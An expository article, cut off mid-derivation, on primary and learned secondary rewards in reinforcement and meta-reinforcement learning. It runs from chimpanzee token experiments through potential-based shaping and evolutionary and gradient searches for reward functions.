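# Primary and secondary reward functions in meta-reinforcement learning

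## Given rewards, learned rewards and learning to learn

A chimpanzee that has learned to exchange poker chips for grapes will work for the chips. The grapes are a primary reward because the animal's innate circuitry makes them rewarding. The chips are a secondary reward, which the animal values only because it has experienced them together with grapes.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward, has the same two categories. The primary reward is a number that comes from outside the learning process, normally from a rule that a designer wrote, such as one point for a won game. Many papers call it extrinsic reward. A secondary reward function is one that the system learns from experience with the primary reward and that then scores states or actions itself, which trains or steers behaviour. The literature usually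 calls it a learned intrinsic reward. Most systems use only the primary reward. Learned rewards appear mainly in meta-reinforcement learning, where training improves a learning algorithm or a part of one. They raise two practical questions: whether a reward learned on some tasks helps on others, and whether it continues to favour what the primary reward favours.

### Chips, clicks and extinction

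John Wolfe ran the classic token experiment at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology and published it in 1936. *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account in Natural History, describes the experiment. Wolfe first taught six young chimpanzees to put a white poker chip into a vending machine, which dropped one grape per chip. He then threw white chips and brass slugs on the floor together. The slugs fitted the slot but released no grapes. At first the animals grabbed both. Within a few days all of them could tell the two apart, and three females in one cage scrambled for the chips, stole them from one another and never touched the slugs. Wolfe then added a second machine, which the chimpanzees worked by lifting a handle. They lifted it as readily for chips they could spend later as for grapes, even against very heavy weights, but they did not lift it for slugs.

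The slugs are the control. They went into the same slot and took the same effort as the chips, so the animals' preference must come from what they had received for each.

A chip's value also depended on the animal's circumstances. A male called Moos, starting with no chips, lifted an eighteen-pound handle until he had 185, which took ten minutes. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it thirteen times. Thirsty animals chose red chips, which bought water, over chips that bought grapes. Another male, Velt, worked hard when he could spend each chip at once but stopped working when he had to wait an hour. A reward function that assigned the same value to every chip would therefore describe these animals badly. It would need the animal's thirst, the number of chips it had saved and the time until it could next spend them among its inputs.

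Psychologists call such a stimulus a conditioned reinforcer, meaning a neutral stimulus that comes to reinforce behaviour after being paired with something that already does. *Function matters*, a review of clicker training, lists two general ways to test for one. The experimenter can see whether the animal learns a new response that produces only the stimulus, or can stop the food and compare how long the old response lasts with and without the stimulus. In something close to the first test, B. F. Skinner found that a click previously paired with food reinforced lever pressing when no food followed, according to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*. The evidence for animal trainers' clickers is weaker. *Function matters* found one attempt to teach a new behaviour with a clicker alone, but the behaviour was pressing a flap, which is much the same movement as the lever press the animal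 had previously made.

If the food stops for good, the token gradually loses its power to reinforce, a process called extinction. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, dogs trained with a marker, a signal that reward is coming, kept responding longer after the rewards stopped, which suggests that the marker had become reinforcing. According to the same study, a marker will eventually lose this power if handlers keep giving it without reward. A similar effect occurs in the token economies run by hospitals, schools and drug clinics, where patients or pupils earn vouchers for desired behaviour. Thrailkill (2013) points out in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change* that the gains commonly wear off once the scheme ends.

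It is still unclear whether a token strengthens the behaviour that earns it or only signals that food is coming. Thrailkill tested this with pigeons that pecked a key to produce tokens, shown as small boxes on a touchscreen. The colour of the key signalled which of two token schedules was running. In a later exchange period, the birds could peck a token to get food. Thrailkill fed the birds before some sessions and measured how much their pecking dropped. If tokens strengthen behaviour, pecking should drop less on the schedule with more tokens. It did, by a small but consistent margin, although the token rate had no consistent effect on the baseline pecking rate. Thrailkill counts this as weak support for strengthening. Earlier experiments by Shahan and Podlesnik, which used a different procedure, had found no extra persistence.

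Tokens are useful in practice because they arrive immediately. The monkeys in *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* got a green token for each correct choice, at the spot they had touched on the screen, but got water only when a row of tokens was full. Learning programs also have difficulty with delayed rewards, and the standard remedy similarly assigns value to the steps before the reward.

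### Reward, return and value

At each time step $t$ an agent is in a state $s_t$, a description of its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action, and pays a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode. These are the terms that Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use, and they are standard. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

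$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a grape two steps away counts for 0.81 of a grape now.

An agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to lift Wolfe's handle, because lifting it brings no direct reward. The agent also needs to estimate the later rewards that each state leads to. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward if the agent follows policy $\pi$.

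Take a chain of three states: at the handle, chip in hand, chip in the slot. Each leads to the next, and from the slot the episode ends with a grape, worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the true values are 1 for the slot, 0.9 for the chip and 0.81 for the handle. An agent that starts without knowing any of this can find the values by temporal-difference learning. Every time it moves from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it makes the update

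$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

The bracket is the temporal-difference error. It is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which contains a step of real experience. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the agent closes each time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and all estimates starting at zero, the first four runs give these values:

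| After run | At the handle | Chip in hand | Chip in the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first run, only the slot's estimated value rises, to 0.5, because the grape arrives there. In the second run, the agent moves from the chip to the slot, so the chip's estimate rises to $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.225$. The handle's estimate doesn't rise until the third run, because value spreads backwards from the food by one state per run.

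Extinction works the same way. If the vending machine is emptied after the estimates have settled at their true values, the first run without a grape halves the slot's value to 0.5 and leaves the chip's at 0.9. On the second run the chip's value drops to 0.675. The handle's value starts to fall only on the third run, to 0.709, and reaches 0.557 after the fourth. An agent with an alternative worth 0.6 would therefore lift the handle four times without reward before switching. Animals' behavior is much less regular than this, but the arithmetic does produce a short period of persistence followed by a decline.

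So a value function looks a lot like a secondary reward. In the third run above, the handle's estimate went up at a step that gave no grape, because the chip arrived. The agent had learned the chip's value from experience with primary reward, and the chip now reinforced the behaviour that came before it.

The chip's 0.9 differs from a reward because it is a forecast, which can be wrong. Each run tests it against the grape, and the error corrects it. Once the forecasts are right, the training signal disappears. With settled values, the step from handle to chip gives an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$. The forecasts predict rewards, but the temporal-difference rule takes the rewards themselves as given, so it cannot show that a reward is mistaken.

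Suppose the forecast is turned into a reward, so that the agent gets 0.9 whenever it takes a chip from the machine, and the agent can also put the chip back. Taking the chip and spending it yields $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, where 0.81 is the discounted value of the grape. Taking the chip and putting it back forever yields $0.9 / (1 - 0.81)$, or about 4.74, so the best policy now never buys a grape.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

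Designers have run into this problem in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent in a bicycle simulation for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same title, gives a simpler example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. The rider now gains 1 point overall by taking one step forward and one step back, and can repeat this for ever.

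Adding rewards to guide learning is called shaping. In the 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that lack one particular form. The safe form starts from a potential $\Phi$, any function that assigns a number to each state. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

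$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem is that adding such a bonus to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason shows up when one adds the bonuses along an episode of $T$ steps, each with its discount:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = [\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

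Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to its first and last terms. The last term is zero if the episode ends in a terminal state with potential zero. If the episode never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. But if a time limit cuts episodes off in states with different potentials, the last term depends on the policy, and an agent could gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

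In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, a step forward earns $-1 + 3 = 2$ and a step back earns $-1 - 3 = -4$. The round trip totals $-2$, the same as before shaping.

Klassen proves the theorem differently, starting from the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of whatever follows. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides turns the equation for the original problem into the one for the shaped problem. This also shows that, under any policy, the shaped value of a state is its original value minus $\Phi(s)$, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. It suggests using the optimal value function, or the closest available estimate of it, as the potential. In the chimpanzee's chain, using the true values gives every step toward the grape a shaped reward of zero and putting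 the chip back a shaped reward of $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. In practice the designer does not know the optimal values and has to estimate them. For an agent crossing a grid in which an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made the link between potentials and values tighter still. (Q-values are values of actions in states.) A learner that receives the shaping bonus makes the same updates throughout its life as a learner that gets no bonus but starts with the potential as its initial estimates. For state values the algebra takes one line. Let $V'$ be the shaped learner's estimates, and write $V = V' + \Phi$. The shaped learner's error is

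$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V'(s') - V'(s) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is the ordinary error for $V$. A potential-based bonus is, in effect, an opening guess about value. Experience with the primary reward then corrects it like any other guess.

That makes potential-based shaping safe but limits what it can do. Ng and colleagues showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee that optimal policies stay optimal. Unless one knows more about the environment, any other added reward may produce a suboptimal policy (rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless). A secondary reward function that does more than supply a head start has no such guarantee, so a person or some process has to check that it helps.

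### Learning inside learning

The obvious way to test a secondary reward is to let an agent learn from it and then measure how much primary reward the agent collects. If the agent collects little, one changes the secondary reward and tries again. Meta-reinforcement learning automates this process of testing and changing the secondary reward.

Beck and colleagues treat a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function $f$. Its input is the data that the agent has gathered so far, and its output is the parameters of a policy. Ordinarily people design $f$. In meta-reinforcement learning, $f$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ of its own, and a second learning process tunes them. The inner loop is $f_\theta$ at work on one task, over what Beck and colleagues call a trial or lifetime: all the episodes through which one agent learns, from its first parameters to its last. The outer loop runs many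 lifetimes, usually on tasks drawn from some distribution $p(M)$, and changes $\theta$ so that the policies coming out of the inner loop do better. In symbols it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=K}^{H} G(\tau_k)\;\middle|\; f_\theta, M\right]\right],$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of the $k$-th episode and $H$ is the length of the lifetime. $K$ is the number of opening episodes that do not count. A larger $K$ gives the agent free time to explore, and the outer loop will then favour learners that take more risks early on.

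Their running example is a robot cook. Each kitchen has its own layout, and pots and spices are hidden in cupboards. In the inner loop, the robot learns its way around one kitchen. The outer loop runs over many training kitchens and improves how the robot learns, so that it can learn a new kitchen quickly. The parameters $\theta$ might be the weights every robot starts with, or they might define the whole learning rule. For learned rewards, $\theta$ holds the parameters of a reward function. The inner loop then trains the agent on this secondary reward, while the $G$ in the outer loop's objective still counts only primary reward.

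The chip machine example can be worked through by hand. Let $\theta$ be a single number, the reward $w$ that the agent receives for taking a chip, and suppose the agent can still put chips back. Some reward is useful because lifetimes are short and a beginner that has never seen a grape come out of the vending machine has no other reason to lift the handle. But too large a reward teaches the agent to shuffle the chip back and forth instead of spending it. Spending the chip returns $w + 0.81$ and shuffling it returns $w/0.19$, so shuffling returns more whenever $w$ exceeds 0.19. The outer loop moves towards smaller values of $w$ without this derivation, because agents with $w = 0.1$ end their lives having eaten grapes and well-trained agents with $w = 0.9$ do not.

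However, the outer loop can correct only problems that arise in its own training. If the training tasks had made it impossible to put chips back, $w = 0.9$ would have looked harmless. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that meta-learning needs far more data than ordinary learning, and that because it fits a learning algorithm to its training tasks, the algorithm may do worse on others. Instead of writing the algorithm, people have to build training environments and choose which parts of the algorithm can be adjusted. In some work, the outer loop runs alongside ordinary training on a single task.

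### Where an agent can keep what it pursues

After this kind of training, knowledge of what to pursue can be stored in an explicit reward function, a value function, or a policy's weights and memory.

The number $w$ is part of an explicit reward function, so a researcher can read it, plot it, or use it to train a new agent with a different network or body. In the simple scheme above, $w$ stays fixed within a lifetime, so an agent that finds the vending machine empty keeps earning $w$ for every chip.

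A value function would reflect the empty machine within a few runs, but it combines what is worth having with how to get it. Moving the vending machine one step further from the handle lowers the value of holding a chip from 0.9 to 0.81, although grapes are as good as ever. The old table of values is then wrong until the agent relearns it, whereas a reward function that scored eating grapes would still be right.

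A policy can pursue chips without a separate reward function that assigns them a value. Beck and colleagues point out that an agent in meta-reinforcement learning cannot observe which task it is in. It sees states, its own previous actions and the rewards that followed, and to act well it must base its choices on that whole history or a summary of it. A network with memory, such as those trained in recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, can do this with its weights frozen. It can learn early in a lifetime that chips buy food and slugs do not, retain that information in memory, and act on it. Such an agent pursues an implicit reward, which is represented in its weights or memory rather than written out as a separate function. To identify that reward, a researcher has to probe the network or change the situation and observe what the agent does.

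Behavior alone may not show why an animal keeps working for a learned reward. Andrade et al. (2017) trained pigeons to peck for tokens that they could exchange for food or water, and then made both freely available outside the sessions. The birds produced and exchanged far fewer tokens, as expected if they valued tokens only for the food and water. But they did not stop, and some pecking continued even in conditions where it no longer produced tokens. A remaining liking for tokens, an outdated prediction of food and a habit of pecking would all look the same to an observer.

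## Searching for reward functions by evolution, 1991 to 2010

In the vending-machine example, an outer loop chose the reward for a chip based on whether the agents ended up eating grapes. Natural selection acts on animals in much the same way, and the first researchers to search for reward functions copied it directly.

### An inherited evaluation

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) investigated whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. (Later papers often date the work to 1991.) It simulated a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees for shelter. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move, and the evaluation network turned the same input into a number scoring how good the situation was.

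During a creature's life, learning changed the action network and left the evaluation network as it was at birth. The training signal was the change in the score from one step to the next,

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is what the creature senses at step $t$ and $E$ is its evaluation network. If the score went up, the creature became more likely to make the same move in that situation again. If it went down, the move became less likely.

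A creature born with a high score for nearby plants would therefore learn to walk towards plants, while one born with a high score for nearby carnivores would learn just as readily to walk towards carnivores and would probably die before it had offspring. Evolution was the outer loop. Creatures that ate enough could reproduce and pass on their networks with mutations, so evaluation networks that trained useful behaviour could spread without Ackley and Littman specifying which scores were right.

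The signal was an undiscounted potential-based bonus with the evaluation as its potential, so a creature gained nothing overall by stepping back and forth. But unlike the agents Ng and colleagues studied, these creatures had no other reward that could correct a bad potential. An error in the evaluation network lasted for a creature's whole life, and only selection could remove it from the population.

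In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argued that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has some innate evaluation of how its actions affect its reproduction. Pain is one example, since many things that damage an animal also hurt, and the animal tends to avoid them. Batali and Grundy concluded that the evaluation must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

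Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. However, they published no confidence intervals or statistical tests and left out the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulated world, released their code and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature. Each trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps.

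| Creatures | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but it beat learning alone by only 6 percent, and evolution alone did worse than walking at random. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo got a bigger improvement by replacing both networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, which raised mean survival under learning and evolution to 1,277 steps. They capped the trials at 2,000 steps because of their hardware. This left little time for selection, so the experiment is a weak test of how well evolved evaluations could work in the long run.

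### The best reward for a given learner

Ackley and Littman had no general theory of which evaluation a creature ought to inherit. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed one. A longer treatment followed in 2010 from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They define the optimal reward function as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,].$$

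Here $A$ is a particular learner, with its algorithm and memory, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions that could drive it. $P(\mathcal{E})$ is a distribution over environments. The learner is given a reward function $r_A$ and acts in an environment $E$ drawn from this distribution. Its history $h$ records everything it observed and did in its lifetime. The environment and the learner are both partly random, so the same pairing can produce different histories, and $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ is their distribution. The fitness function $F$ assigns each history a single number. The optimal reward function is the one whose histories have the highest average fitness.

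This is the robot cook's outer-loop objective, with fitness replacing the summed returns. Fitness is measured over the agent's whole lifetime, including its poor early attempts, so it depends on how quickly the reward function makes the agent learn as well as on the agent's final policy. The result also depends on $A$, so the best reward function for one learner may be bad for another.

Singh and colleagues require $\mathcal{R}_A$ to include the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives for whatever raises its fitness. The optimal reward therefore never has lower expected fitness than the fitness-based one. The definition alone does not show that the optimal reward ever does better, so they ran experiments.

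### Water, boxes and worms

The first experiment in the 2009 paper takes place on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. Each meal stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

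The agent learned by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured how much the agent ate over 75,000 steps. Many of them beat the best fitness-based reward, and all of those penalised thirst. The winner gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 per step.

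The size of the thirst penalty mattered a great deal. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so at 0.04 a step it avoids a total penalty of about 0.4. A meal eaten without thirst raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5, a gain of 0.51. A drink is therefore worth slightly less than a meal under the winning reward function. With much larger penalties, the agent was free of thirst for far more of the time but ate too little.

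The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens one, it is half-open for a single step, in which the agent can eat, and after that the food has escaped. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version the agent lived for 10,000 steps. In the other it lived for 20,000, but there was no food in the first half, so no reward function could raise its fitness above zero until step 10,000. These are the best of the 54,000 reward functions tried, with the best fitness-based ones beside them:

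| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
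| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the best reward function gave a hungry agent more reward for opening a box than for any other hungry state, although fitness counted only eating. When food was available only in the second half of the agent's life, the higher reward was still a penalty, −0.01 instead of −0.05. This difference was enough to make the agent spend the first half opening boxes and learning the way between them. When food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant rate from the start, whereas the agent with the fitness-based reward first had to learn that boxes contained food.

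Under the best reward function, the agent ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while under the fitness-based one it mostly waited beside one box until that box closed. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running would be the better policy. An open box stays open for ten steps on average, and the trip between boxes takes fewer. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents did not stop to eat.

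The small negative rewards for ordinary hungry states also help the agent explore. Its estimates start near zero, so these rewards soon make the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it has not, and it tries the untried ones too. Fitness-based rewards that gave zero for every hungry state did not encourage exploration in this way and did much worse.

The 2010 paper added a different kind of agent, one that builds a model of its world and plans with it. The world has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent can see the worm only when standing on the same square. Once the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. To plan well, the agent would have to remember which ends it had visited since its last meal, but its model uses only what the agent currently observes. The model therefore predicts food where the agent has found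 it before, even though an agent that waits where it last ate will never find another worm.

Singh and colleagues gave this agent a reward with two parts,

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. An action last taken two steps ago earns half of $\beta_c$, and one last taken a hundred steps ago earns 99 percent of it. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the agents ate as follows:

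| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. The best reward function weighted doing something the agent had not done recently almost seven times as heavily as eating. It still had to reward eating, because otherwise the agent could stand on a worm without eating it.

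These experiments show that such rewards exist, but not how often a search would find one. The researchers chose which features the reward functions could use, and in the worm world they chose the second feature because they expected exploration to help. They also tested the best reward functions on the same kinds of worlds they had used in the search.

### What the learner cannot do for itself

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of rewarding an agent for drinking water or opening boxes is to make up for the agent's limitations. An agent that could work out everything that leads to food would not need these rewards. In the box world, the agent's life is generally too short for Q-learning to reach the best policy. In the worm world, the agent has too little memory, which a longer life would not solve. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate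 Agent Boundedness* (2010), and Sorg wrote a dissertation on designing rewards for bounded agents, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

Limited planning depth has the same effect, as the chip machine shows. Suppose an agent adds up the rewards of its next two steps and ignores everything later. With no reward for chips, it has no reason to lift the handle, because the grape is three steps away. If taking a chip gives a reward of $w = 0.9$, the agent lifts the handle. Once it has the chip, the grape is only two steps away. Inserting the chip and collecting the grape is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, while returning the chip and taking it again is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the agent chooses the grape.

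An agent that can plan without limit does not need this help, because at the handle it can foresee that a chip leads to a grape. The same $w = 0.9$ would only make it take and return chips forever.

Singh and colleagues say that with enough time, a stable environment, a suitable description of the state and an algorithm that converges, a simple fitness-based reward would lead to the fitness-maximising policy, so no other reward could lead to a better one. They cite a similar result from economics by Samuelson and Swinkels, in which someone who fully understood how the world works would do strictly better by maximising their expected number of descendants than by also valuing food and sex. Without that understanding, it helps to value such intermediate steps. Singh and colleagues add that even an agent that eventually finds the best policy has only one lifetime, and its total fitness usually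 depends more on how fast it learns than on the policy it ends up with.

Potential-based shaping cannot replace these rewards. It does not change the optimal policy, and in the worm world the optimal policy under the agent's faulty model is to get stuck. In the box world, the agent could unlearn a shaping bonus during the 10,000 steps without food, before opening boxes became useful.

Designers normally avoid rewarding intermediate steps. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises using reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider that good advice for people who write rewards by hand, because of failures like the circling bicycle. Their search could include such rewards safely, at least in the worlds it tried, because it measured the fitness that each candidate reward function produced.

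This testing requires a lot of computation. Evaluating 54,000 reward functions over 200 lifetimes each takes 10.8 million lifetimes, and Singh and colleagues did not try to search efficiently. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the existing results as "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, because they show that helpful reward functions exist but not whether a designer with limited resources should use some of them to search for one.

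*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum et al., 2010) used a more flexible search. In genetic programming, the candidates are small computer programs. The search runs them, keeps the better ones and alters and recombines their code to produce new candidates. Niekum and colleagues used reward functions as the programs and scored each one by how well an agent learned with it. They found programs that outperformed the natural task reward and identified three classes of problems where a search should help. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), which describes a more recent search over innate drives, lists these classes as distributions of environments, environments that change over time and short lifetimes. The box experiment had all three, because the boxes moved between lifetimes, food could appear halfway through a life, and the agent died before it had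 finished learning. Later researchers replaced trial and selection with gradients, which indicate how to change a reward function after far fewer lifetimes.

### Fitness, innate reward and learned reward

Singh and colleagues call the reward function that evolution finds the *primary* reward, which is the normal usage for animals. Above it is fitness, which no animal receives as a signal. Biology therefore has three levels (fitness, primary reward and secondary reward), and the terms "primary" and "secondary" refer to different levels depending on whether the learner is an animal or a program with a designer.

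| Level | In an animal | In the box world | In meta-reinforcement learning with a designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Reproductive success | Food eaten in a lifetime | Primary reward, such as points for winning |
| Innate reward | Sweetness, pain, curiosity | The numbers found by the search | Secondary reward function learned in the outer loop |
| Learned reward | A chip that buys grapes | The values of squares on the way to a box | Value function learned in the inner loop |

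The innate level holds what is useful in all the environments, while the learned level holds what is specific to one. Boxes contained food in every lifetime, so the search could build in a reward for opening them. The boxes were in different corners in different lifetimes, so each agent had to learn the route to them. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network fits this scheme less well, because it was innate but scored situations much as a value function does. Singh and colleagues describe it as a secondary reward function that evolution produced directly.

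Psychologists once argued over whether curiosity is a primary or a secondary reward. In Clark Hull's drive theory, animals have a few innate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and anything else becomes rewarding through its association with them. Exploration would then be a secondary reward, like Wolfe's chips. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food. A chance to explore also keeps reinforcing other behaviour without further pairing, whereas a token stops doing so unless it can still be exchanged for something. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

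Singh and colleagues therefore treat curiosity as innate, like hunger, and see only a difference of degree between the two. Eating leads to offspring more directly than play does, but both are only predictors of reproductive success, and so is sex. Such predictors can fail, as when animals eagerly eat food that does nothing apparent for their bodily needs.

### Starting without a reward function

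The research agenda in Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same biological fact. Nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led to preferences of some kind. Belikov asks whether a few general rewards, which an agent can compute from its own observations in any environment, could produce adaptive behaviour without an external objective. Belikov does not propose to evolve a reward function for a chosen measure of fitness.

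One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid S = s).$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over the ways of choosing actions in state $s$. In the middle of an empty grid, four moves lead to four different squares, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it was. That leaves three possible outcomes, which gives $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, so an agent with this reward would prefer the middle.

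Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for reaching varied states could settle in a small area and do nothing but switch between the many states available there. One of Belikov's proposed experiments would limit the agent's resources so that it could not keep doing this. The agent would then have to find energy, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did, although its reward function would include no term for food. Belikov has not yet reported results.

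## Learning a reward function by gradient, 2018 to 2023

Singh and colleagues found their reward for opening boxes by trying 54,000 reward functions one at a time, which was feasible because each function was a short list of numbers. A neural network that takes the screen of a video game as input and outputs a reward can have more than a million adjustable weights, and nobody can try every setting. Gradient methods instead calculate, for all the weights at once, whether a small increase in each would raise or lower the primary reward.

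The gradient is awkward to calculate because a secondary reward affects performance only indirectly, by changing what the agent learns and therefore what it does. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis avoided part of this problem by using agents that planned but did not learn, so only the reward function changed. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn.

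### Differentiating through a policy update

These agents learn by policy gradient. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a network, and the agent changes them directly so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. (Earlier, $\theta$ stood for whatever the outer loop adjusts. From here on it belongs to the policy, and $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the reward function.) After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and collecting return $G_t$ from then on, the agent makes the update

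$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient on the right makes that action more likely. The return determines how far they move, and a negative return reverses the direction.

In the method of Zheng and colleagues, the return in this update adds up both rewards, $r_t + \lambda\, r_\eta(s_t, a_t)$, where $r_\eta$ is the learned reward and $\lambda$ its weight. The updated policy $\theta'$ then gets a score, $J(\theta')$, which counts primary reward alone. The chain rule connects that score to the reward's parameters:

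$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')\; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The left-hand factor is an ordinary policy gradient, which gives the effect of the new policy parameters on primary return. The right-hand factor gives the effect of the reward function on those parameters. The old parameters and the primary reward count as constants here, so only the learned part of the return remains:

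$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$
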